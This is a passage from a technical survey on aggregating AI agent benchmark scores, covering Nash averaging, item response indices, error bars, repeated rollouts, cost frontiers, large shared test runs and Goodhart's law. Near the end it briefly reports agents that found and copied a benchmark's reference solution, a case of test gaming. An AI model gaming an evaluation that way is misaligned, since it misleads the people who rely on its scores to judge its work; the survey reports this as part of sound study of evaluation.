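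The result changes if evaluators first normalise each test to run from 0 to 1. Coding then gets half the weight, and web browsing and customer service get a quarter each, which produces a tie. With the copy, the two coding tests get a quarter each and the tie remains. The method also treats web browsing and customer service as copies, because these two agents happen to score the same on both. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a difference between environments unless it shows up in the agents' scores.

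Nash averages can also be unstable. If B's raw coding score had been 56, coding would still have zero weight and A's Nash average would still be 40. If it had been 54, coding would be B's weakest test and its weight would jump to 37%, raising A's average to 54.6, level with B's. A two-point difference could easily be noise. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the old equilibrium stays nearly optimal after a small change in the scores, but they also show that the equilibrium itself can jump.

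They applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari environments, counting a human player as one of the agents. The human tied with the best programs. They concluded that the programs had appeared superior because the collection contained too many games that suited them. All agents that receive positive probability at an equilibrium have equal Nash averages, so the tie itself is less informative than the fact that the human was among those agents.

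*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may let a few tests decide the ranking even when there is plenty of data, and that a method that ignores copies gives users no way to mark some tests as more important. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, an existing voting method, extended from votes to scores. Nash averaging seems most useful as a check on a plain average. If the two disagree, the choice of tests probably matters a lot.

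### Item response models

The methods described so far work best when every agent has taken every test, which is rarely true of published results. Item response theory comes from education, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. It jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty, using the cases where several test-takers sat the same test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this to language models. In mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

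expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range of capability.

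Epoch AI fits all these quantities at once with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each. Epoch AI reports the mean capability with a 90% interval. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model must have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how far a model is from the benchmark's level. New results can slightly shift the values of old models, even when those models' scores have not changed.

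An item response model does not solve the problem of copies. Take the simplest version, where every test has the same number of pass-or-fail tasks, and choose the abilities that make the observed results most likely. Each agent's ability then satisfies

Σ *α* × (observed score) = Σ *α* × (expected score),

where both sums run over the tests. The right-hand side rises with ability, so the agent with the higher slope-weighted total gets the higher ability. If the slopes are equal, the ranking is the same as for a plain average. B leads on three tests, and A leads after the copy.

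The ECI uses a different probability model for the scores, but it too counts each benchmark as separate evidence. Adding a copy of a benchmark would therefore also give more weight to one skill and make the interval too narrow. To avoid this, the ECI depends on Epoch AI choosing benchmarks that differ enough from one another, which Epoch AI says it aims to do.

| Method | A and B on three tests | A and B with the copy |
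|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 53.3 and 56.7 | 60.0 and 57.5 |
| Average within domains first | 53.3 and 56.7 | 53.3 and 56.7 |
| Average after normalising to 0–1 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Win rate | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Nash average, raw scores | 40 and 55 | 40 and 55 |
| Nash average after normalising to 0–1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Item response, equal slopes | B ahead | A ahead |

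### Why varied benchmarks have unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem implies that ordinal benchmarks must have some flaw, but not how bad it is in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much the ranking of models differs from test to test. It is 0 when all the tests give the same ranking and about 1 when the rankings look random. Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that Zhang and Hardt could produce by altering things that should be irrelevant.

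For cardinal benchmarks, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's expected score on that test towards the same value, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. The test therefore has less influence on the average. In the example, randomising half of the web and service answers would change the ranking exactly as copying the coding test would. A would overtake B once more than a third of those answers were randomised.

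Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would disturb the ranking most in seven language and vision benchmarks. One measure of disturbance was the share of model pairs that changed order, which had a correlation of 0.96 with diversity. OpenLLM, a varied collection of language tests, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could change order. For SuperGLUE, a more uniform collection, the figures were 0.13 and 12%.

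For eleven ordinal benchmarks, the study ranked the top fifth of the models, then looked for the set of weaker models that would change this ranking most when added. The correlation between the size of this change and the benchmark's diversity was lower, at 0.61. In more than half of these benchmarks, though, adding weaker models could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking.

The trade-off is an observed pattern and does not follow from Arrow's theorem, but it makes sense arithmetically, because weights can change the ranking only when the tests disagree. The noise was extreme, since the search could randomise about 99% of a test's answers. That comes close to deleting the test, which many people would call a relevant change. But even when at least half of the answers had to stay intact, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs could still change order.

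None of these benchmarks tested agents over many steps, so the exact figures may not carry over to benchmarks that do. The same arithmetic still applies, so the overall ranking on a benchmark covering code, websites and customer service is likely to depend heavily on the weights. Making the tests more alike would stabilise the ranking but defeat the purpose of having many environments. It's better to publish the weights and show how the ranking changes with them.

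### Sampling error

Each score is only an estimate, which none of the methods above account for. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. For *n* independent tasks and a pass rate of *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Harbor-Index, for example, has 82 tasks and a top score of 25.6%. For a score of 25% on 82 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/82), or 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 16% to 34%.

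If two agents at this level took separate samples of 82 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 times as large, or 6.8 points. A gap would have to exceed 13 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. When both agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can do better by comparing them task by task. Miller's formula for the standard error of a paired difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*ρ* SE_A SE_B),

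where *ρ* is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks. Pairing helps if *ρ* is positive, meaning that the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks.

Suppose one agent solves 22 of the 82 tasks and another solves 14, a gap of 9.8 points. Without pairing, the standard error of the gap is 6.4 points, so the gap could well be chance. Now suppose both agents solved the same 13 tasks, the first alone solved nine more, and the second alone solved one more. The paired standard error is then only 3.7 points, and the gap is hard to attribute to chance. But if the agents had only four successes in common, about as many as chance would produce, the paired standard error would be 6.4 points and pairing would not help.

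Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. With 82 tasks and a score of 25%, a gap of about 9 points is therefore enough to be statistically significant, while an unpaired test would need 13.

All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the 82 tasks were 41 pairs of exact copies, the standard error at 25% would be 6.8 points, not 4.8. Miller recommends a formula that accounts for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. Near-copies in a composite benchmark therefore shift the average and make it look more precise than it is.

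### Repeated rollouts and consistency

Agents' results also vary between attempts at the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two attempts by one model at a coding task diverged. The attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce one at a time. Then one began "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and eventually broke the program, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

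Averaging over repeated rollouts reduces this noise, but it can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Miller works out a case in which the agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. With *K* rollouts per task, the variance of the score is (1 + 2/*K*)/3 times its value with one rollout. Two rollouts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of rollouts can cut it by more than two thirds, so evaluators need more tasks to reduce it further.

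Repeats help more in paired comparisons, because pairing already removes much of the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang gives figures for models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points, pairing reduces this to 8, and pairing with averaging over repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. These counts account only for randomness between runs. With that many runs, evaluators can establish that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but to make a claim about software repair in general, they also have to allow for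 the choice of tasks.

Evaluators need repeated runs even at temperature 0, because results still vary between runs and the setting can change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the same scaffold when the temperature was set to 0. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so also changes the behavior being measured.

Repeated rollouts also show whether an agent is dependable. If *c* of *m* rollouts on a task succeeded, the unbiased estimate of pass^k, the probability that all *k* rollouts succeed, is (*c* choose *k*)/(*m* choose *k*). The unbiased estimate of pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* rollouts succeeds, is 1 − (*m* − *c* choose *k*)/(*m* choose *k*). Evaluators then average these estimates over tasks. In its own training scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average rollout,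 52.9% at least once in five rollouts (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five (pass^5).

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a separate measure of consistency, which is the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over tasks, where *p̂* is the observed success rate on a task. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others scores 1, while one that solves every task half of the time scores 0, although both have a pass rate of 50%. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside the pass rate. With few rollouts, it also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. With three rollouts per task, an agent whose true consistency is 0 would score 0.33 on average.

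### Accuracy and cost

Cost is hard to include in a single score because doing so requires a fixed exchange rate between dollars and correct answers. Evaluators can avoid this by plotting accuracy against cost. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Anyone who cares only about accuracy and cost can ignore all other agents.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) draws straight lines between agents on the frontier and keeps the outer boundary, because users can combine agents. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 60% at $5. A user who picks between them with equal probability for each task will solve 50% at $3 on average. A third agent that solves 45% at $3 would be on the frontier if agents were only compared one to one, since neither of the others is both cheaper and more accurate. It falls inside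 the new boundary because the mixture solves more tasks at the same cost.

The frontier depends on how evaluators measure cost. Kapoor and colleagues got quite different frontiers when they measured it in dollars and in tokens. The scores are also noisy. An agent can reach the frontier through a lucky run, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so points on a frontier need error bars as much as leaderboard scores do.

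### One index or a profile of scores

A single index is useful because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Shi and colleagues calculated the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between 16 systems, and it explained 67.1% of the variance across benchmarks. A single number can therefore capture much of the variation between systems. It is especially useful for tracking progress over years, as new benchmarks replace those that have become too easy.

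Across individual tasks, however, the best combination explained only 32.0%. Some of the drop comes from noise that averaging over a benchmark removes, but some may come from real differences in skill. Testing a wide range of systems also makes a general factor look strong. But a buyer usually chooses between a few good agents, which may differ much less in general ability than in what each does best.

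Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI can give a low score to a specialised model that is very capable in its own field, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for the first two, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from that domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so these indices can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

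A profile's usefulness depends on its categories, and giving one score per benchmark may divide abilities in the wrong places. When Shi and colleagues tried to predict results on some tasks from results on others, tasks from other benchmarks gave better predictions than tasks from the same benchmark in 17 of 54 cases. A benchmark's name is therefore not always a reliable guide to the skill it tests.

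Profiles also need much more data. If 82 tasks covered eight domains equally, each domain would have about ten tasks, and the standard error of its score would be nearly 14 points at a 25% pass rate. Most of the peaks and dips in such a profile would be noise. A small composite test can support little more than an overall score with an error bar.

With enough tasks in each domain, a profile is a better basis for choosing an agent than an index. It would show that A is much better at coding and B is moderately better at the other two jobs. A buyer who knows how much of their work is coding can then choose A if that share is above 43% and B if it is below. An index already has a coding share built in, and adding a benchmark can change that share unintentionally.

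## What large shared test runs have found

Five large runs published in 2025 and 2026 tested many agents in many environments under common rules. Kapoor and colleagues carried out the first, on HAL, for about $40,000. Shi and colleagues carried out two with Harbor, one on a wide collection of adapted benchmarks and one on the much smaller Harbor-Index. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* reports a fourth, on General AgentBench. The fifth, reported in Berseth's *Agentick* (2026), compared language-model agents with programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) on small grid-based games.

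| Run | Published | Agents | Environments | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | October 2025 | 9 models, one or two scaffolds per benchmark | 9 benchmarks | 21,730 |
| Harbor, wide run | September 2026 | 8 models, two scaffolds each | 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks | about 300,000 |
| Harbor-Index | September 2026 | 9 models, two scaffolds each | 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks | 1,476 |
| General AgentBench | 2026 | 10 models, two tool settings | 496 tasks from 7 benchmarks | about 15,000 in the general setting |
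| Agentick | May 2026 | 31 configurations | 37 games at four difficulty levels | 108,550 |

Most of these scores are old. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had stopped adding new models to HAL so they could study reliability, and the newest models listed were a year old. Harbor's public leaderboard for Harbor-Index was still empty in July 2026. The best agents on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 hard tasks, in August 2026 were GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%. None of the five runs includes either model, so the runs are more useful for comparing ways of building and running agents than for judging how good agents are now.

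### Accuracy and cost

Model prices in HAL ranged from 10 cents per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, reached the frontier of accuracy and cost on only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven. A weak agent can be on the frontier if it is cheap enough, so this doesn't make Gemini 2.0 Flash a good choice for hard work. But higher spending often improved accuracy very little. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse scored 40.0% for $1,577.

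GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest Harbor-Index score in the September 2026 paper. It solved 28.0% of tasks, up from 25.6% in the earlier release post, and a full run cost $178. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code solved 20.7% for $269, and the open-weight model GLM 5.2 in Terminus 2 solved 9.8% for $52.

On six of HAL's nine benchmarks, more accurate agents tended to use more tokens. In Harbor's wide run, however, the three strongest models used fewer tokens than the other five at every level of difficulty. On the easiest tasks, where weaker models misread instructions and repeated tool calls, the strongest three used 42% as many tokens as the others. The mix of models probably explains the difference. HAL included several models both with and without extended reasoning, which uses extra tokens, whereas in the wide run Shi and colleagues compared flagship models with smaller ones from the same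 three companies.

The flagship models still cost two to three times as much per attempt as the others. Shi and colleagues found that the flagships' accuracy advantage was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. This pattern is partly automatic, because they defined difficulty by the same agents' average score. If nearly every agent passes a task, or nearly every agent fails it, no group can be far ahead.

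### More reasoning and longer attempts

Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 36 comparisons across benchmarks and scaffolds. Higher effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of them. They describe this in the abstract as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Most of the scores come from single runs. If effort made no difference, slightly under half of the comparisons would show a gain by chance, and 15 of 36 did. This is decent evidence against a large, dependable benefit, but not evidence that more reasoning does harm. The result may not hold for reasoning budgets much larger than the 4,096 tokens that the Claude models got.

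General AgentBench tested longer attempts by prompting agents to keep working whenever they tried to stop before using up a set token budget. With Qwen3-235B on search tasks, each budget increase from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens brought a statistically significant gain, but the next increase, to 128,000, did not. Other models stopped improving at different budgets, and some got worse from the start. Individual tasks switched between success and failure as the budget grew, partly through randomness, because the agent started each attempt from scratch.

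Giving agents four separate attempts instead of one increased the chance of at least one success by roughly half on average. The final result did not always improve, because the agents had to pick their best attempt without knowing the answer and often picked badly. Extra attempts are therefore most valuable where there is another way to check for success, such as a programmer's existing tests.

### Relevant tools or every tool

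In General AgentBench's general setting, where agents see every benchmark's tools, GPT-5 lost 13.8 points on average, but the losses varied by benchmark. Its score fell from 60% to 32% on the customer-service benchmark Tau2-Bench and from 45.0% to 27.4% on the search benchmark BrowseComp. Both drops are nearly three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Its score on MathHay, a test of mathematical reasoning over long documents, stayed at 64.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost the opposite pattern, falling from 61.3% to 24.0% on MathHay while both of its coding scores stayed the same.

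Claude Sonnet 4.5's published average fell from 48.4% to 45.0%, almost entirely because the two figures were calculated differently. The 48.4% is a plain average of the seven benchmarks. The 45.0% is an average of four domain scores, each calculated by pooling the tasks in that domain, which is also how GPT-5's figures were calculated. When the same method is used for both figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average falls from 45.1% to 45.0% by domain, or from 48.4% to 48.0% by benchmark. Gains on search and mathematics almost cancelled a large loss on MCP-Bench, a test of tool use.

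Which model leads in the general setting also depends on the averaging method. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 47.1% to 45.0% when each domain counts equally, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads 48.0% to 45.9% when each benchmark counts equally. Mathematics, GPT-5's best domain, has only one benchmark, so it gets a quarter of the weight under the first method and a seventh under the second.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

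Agentick puts very different kinds of agent into the same games, which include mazes, sliding puzzles and herding sheep into a pen. Its score is

(agent's return − random return) / (reference return − random return),

where the return is the total reward in a game. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and one that matches a reference program written for that game scores 1.

The best agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that Berseth had trained on 250,000 examples of the reference programs' moves. It scored 0.447, compared with 0.228 without that training. GPT-5 mini, with no training on the games, scored 0.309, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 0.287.

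This ranking is weak evidence of which approach is better in general, because the agents were prepared so differently. PPO trained a separate program for every game and difficulty level, 148 in all, with two million steps of practice each, while GPT-5 mini played every game without prior practice. The PPO programs received small grey images, and the language models received a text map. Berseth acknowledges that the agents were not matched on computing power, supervision or form of input. The language models from the major companies were also cheaper versions, not flagships.

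PPO succeeded more often than GPT-5 mini on the easy levels (61% vs. 49%) but less often on the expert levels (10% vs. 19%). PPO led in games with several characters, and GPT-5 mini led in games that require adapting to new rules or noisy observations. The trained Qwen model led in the other four categories. It had practised the same games with different layouts, so its lead shows that it could handle new layouts, but not whether it could handle unfamiliar games. GPT-5 mini's lead in adaptation would be more interesting for a general agent, but that category has only three games.

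Berseth also varied the scaffold by adding a prompt to reason briefly before each move. This raised the untrained Qwen3.5-4B's score from 0.023, barely better than random play, to 0.228. After training on the reference moves, the model scored about the same without the prompt (0.447) as with it (0.444).

### Task-specific, general and commercial scaffolds

In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues ran twelve model settings in both a task-specific scaffold and a general one of their own. The task-specific scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It also did better in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. The CORE-Bench result is weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen by chance about one time in seven. The general scaffold was cheaper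 in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Two months later, a new scaffold overturned the CORE-Bench rankings. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the HAL team, replaced the task-specific scaffold, CORE-Agent, with one that used Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78%, according to the team's December 2025 account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the score to 95%, and declared the benchmark solved. The fair comparison is between 78% and 42%, because Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a hand-checked score only for the Claude Code run. That run cost $87, while the CORE-Agent runs with the same model cost $153 and $169.

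The score of Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly older model, fell instead, from 51% in CORE-Agent to 42% in Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so the drop is only four tasks and could easily be chance. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, or 3.7 standard errors. The two models' changes under the new scaffold differ by about three standard errors, so that difference is probably also real.

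On Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues ran nine models once per task in Terminus 2 and once in a second scaffold. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used their makers' own scaffolds, and all three did better there than in Terminus 2:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Maker's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 13.4% |

The other six models used Claude Code as their second scaffold. Three did slightly better in Terminus 2, one did slightly better in Claude Code, and two did equally well in both.

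Terminal-Bench's release post compared the scaffolds task by task, using the earlier results, and found no statistically significant difference. GPT-5.5 solved 20 tasks in Codex and 17 in Terminus 2, but only 11 in both. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 13 and 14 tasks in its two scaffolds, with 5 solved in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 10 and 6, with 1 solved in both.

The agents' inconsistency could explain even overlaps this small. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of solving a task on any attempt, whatever the scaffold. Among the tasks it solves at least once in two attempts, it will solve a share of *p*/(2 − *p*) both times. That is 43% if *p* is 0.6 and 11% if *p* is 0.2. The observed overlaps were 42% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Inconsistency doesn't explain the gap on tasks with pictures, because Terminus 2 can't display them.

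### Why HAL and Harbor-Index seem to disagree

Changing the scaffold nearly doubled one model's score in HAL but made no significant difference on Harbor-Index. Both results can be right, partly because the projects compared different kinds of scaffold. HAL compared a scaffold designed for one benchmark with the team's own general one, and later compared a research scaffold with a commercial product, Claude Code. Harbor-Index compared mature general-purpose scaffolds, none of them designed for its tasks. Scores should differ less between two good scaffolds than between a good one and a mediocre one. HAL's results also don't show that general scaffolds are inherently worse. Claude Code is a general coding tool, and the top three entries on HAL's leaderboard for GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, all use the team's general scaffold.

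The models were different too. HAL's team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. Training can change how much a scaffold matters, as it did for Agentick's Qwen model, but that result doesn't show that the same thing happened with Claude. The Harbor-Index scores slightly support the tuning explanation. The three models that ran in their makers' scaffolds solved 51 tasks in those scaffolds and 38 in Terminus 2, while the other six solved 25 in Claude Code and 29 in Terminus 2.

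The way Harbor-Index selected tasks probably hid some scaffold effects. Its difficulty filter ran 18 attempts per task, half with the makers' scaffolds and half with Terminus 2, and removed tasks with more than six successes. A task that the makers' scaffolds always solved and Terminus 2 never did would have nine successes, so the filter removed the tasks on which the choice of scaffold mattered most.

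Harbor-Index is also too small to detect moderate effects. In the release post's comparison, GPT-5.5 solved nine tasks only in Codex and six only in Terminus 2. With 15 such tasks, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the split were at least 12 to 3, which is a gap of 11 percentage points. The 8.5-point gap in the later paper could be a real effect that the benchmark is too small to confirm.

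With far more tasks, Shi and colleagues did find scaffold effects. In the wide run, they estimated the average effect of each model and each scaffold, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. The best and worst models differed by 45.1 points, and the best and worst scaffolds by 8.7. They conclude that the model matters more, which is true of their sample. But that sample runs from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5-nano, and the gap between models would be much smaller among leading models alone. Averaging also hides cases like CORE-Bench, where a scaffold helped one model and perhaps hurt another.

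For someone choosing between the best models, the scaffold can matter as much as the model. On Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were 0.3 points apart when each ran in its maker's scaffold. In the Terminus 2 scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points lower and Claude Fable 5 scored 2.7 points lower.

### Causes, and use outside the test

Large test runs often reveal patterns but rarely show what caused them. Claude Code differs from CORE-Agent in its prompts, its tools and how it recovers from errors, so we can't tell which of these helped raise the score from 42% to 78%. General AgentBench's general setting gives agents irrelevant tools, and the descriptions of those tools make the input longer. Either the extra choices or the longer input could have caused GPT-5's fall. Agentick's test of the reasoning prompt is closer to a controlled experiment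 because the model, games and layouts stayed the same.

Logs have the same limitation. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may help, but agents may also have more opportunity to check when a task is going well. To find out, the team would have had to save each attempt's state at the point of failure, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, but this was too expensive. Terminal-Bench suggests a simpler method, also untried because of its cost, in which a judge guesses why an agent failed, gives it a hint based on that guess and runs it again.

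Accuracy on a benchmark can also be a poor guide to how an agent will perform at work. A web agent that exposes a customer's credit card details gets the same zero as one that declines to answer, though the first failure is far worse. CORE-Bench left out papers whose code took more than 45 minutes to run and asked about only some of each paper's results, so reproducing a whole paper may be harder than a 95% score suggests. HAL could not measure waiting times reliably because it ran hundreds of attempts at once, which triggered the providers' limits and slowed some attempts.

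Single runs can't measure consistency either. Besides consistency, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers how well an agent handles small changes and whether its failures are predictable. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* applies 12 such measures to 15 agents on two benchmarks. Recent models were clearly more capable than earlier ones, but only slightly more reliable.

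## What theory predicts when a test becomes a target

Developers study the scores from test runs like these and change their agents in response, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart originally argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control the outcome. How misleading a benchmark score becomes depends on why it stops tracking what people care about.

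### Four ways for a score and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper's model, someone cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a measure *M*, and accepts any option whose *M* is above a threshold. In agent testing, the options might be versions of an agent, *M* the benchmark score, and *G* how well the agent does the work its users want.

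The simplest mechanism is regressional Goodhart, where the measure equals the goal plus random noise. A very high score then usually reflects both high ability and good luck. If a team tests ten prompts and ships the one with the best score, that prompt will on average do somewhat worse in use than in the test. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose one task in ten has a faulty verifier that rejects correct work. Between 40% and 80%, a higher score mostly means an agent solved more of the sound tasks. An agent that scores 95% must have passed some of the faulty ones, perhaps by recalling a published answer, so the last few points measure something different. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating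 beyond the data and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sudden.

Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a correlation without knowing what causes it. On HAL, agents that checked their work succeeded more often. If that is only because capable agents tend to do both, a team that makes its agent run three checks on every task will increase the number of checks without raising the success rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with models that grade answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the grader learns to reward length, and selecting answers by its grades then produces longer ones that are no better.

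The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly legendary story from colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In agent testing, the second party can be a developer who wants a high rank, or the agent itself. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate their measure. The agents that found and copied FeatureBench's reference solution have since come close to this kind of manipulation.

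### Choosing the best of many variants

Regressional Goodhart is easy to calculate. The observed score of variant *i* is *S*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + *E*ᵢ, where *A*ᵢ is its ability (its true pass rate over all tasks of the same kind) and *E*ᵢ is the error. Picking the variant with the highest *S* favours both a high *A* and a high *E*.

Suppose a team builds 20 variants of an agent, all with a true pass rate of 50%. The variant with the highest score is then the one that got luckiest. On 500 independent tasks, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.24 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 54.2%, which is 4.2 points above the true rate.

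| Equally able variants | Average inflation of the best score, 500 tasks | 82 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 17.9 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants but is much larger on a small test. A company that tries many private variants on a leaderboard and publishes only the best can inflate its score this way without training on any test tasks.

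Choosing the top scorer still helps if the variants differ in ability. Suppose their true pass rates also have a standard deviation of 2.24 points. The winner of 20 will then score 5.9 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to ability and half to luck. In general, the share due to ability is σ_A²/(σ_A² + σ_E²), where σ_A and σ_E are the standard deviations of ability and error.

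*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat and advises "just use Bayes". Here that means multiplying the winner's lead by the share due to ability. This removes the inflation from the estimate if the team has a good idea of how much its variants differ. But if all the scores are equally noisy, the correction shrinks every lead by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same, so the winner may still not be the best variant.

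These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent, which is unrealistic because all the variants attempt the same tasks. If the test happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every score goes up and no variant gains an advantage. Only error that the variants don't share can affect which one wins. If the errors of any two variants have correlation *ρ*, the inflation is √(1 − *ρ*) times as large as it would be with independent errors.

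Wang found that a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.5 and would reduce the 4.2 points to 3.0. Variants of one agent are probably more alike than the models Wang compared, which would lower the inflation further, but not by much if each variant is run only once. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, so the best of twenty runs of exactly the same agent would score about 2.8 points above the agent's average.

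A team can remove this part of the inflation by rerunning the winner and reporting only the new run. The winner may also happen to suit those particular tasks, which inflates its score too, and the team can detect this only by testing it on new tasks.

### Rare but very large errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the consequences of optimising a measure depend critically on how often very large errors occur. Normally distributed errors are seldom huge, whereas long-tailed errors have extreme values that are rare but not negligible, which can make optimisation counterproductive. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

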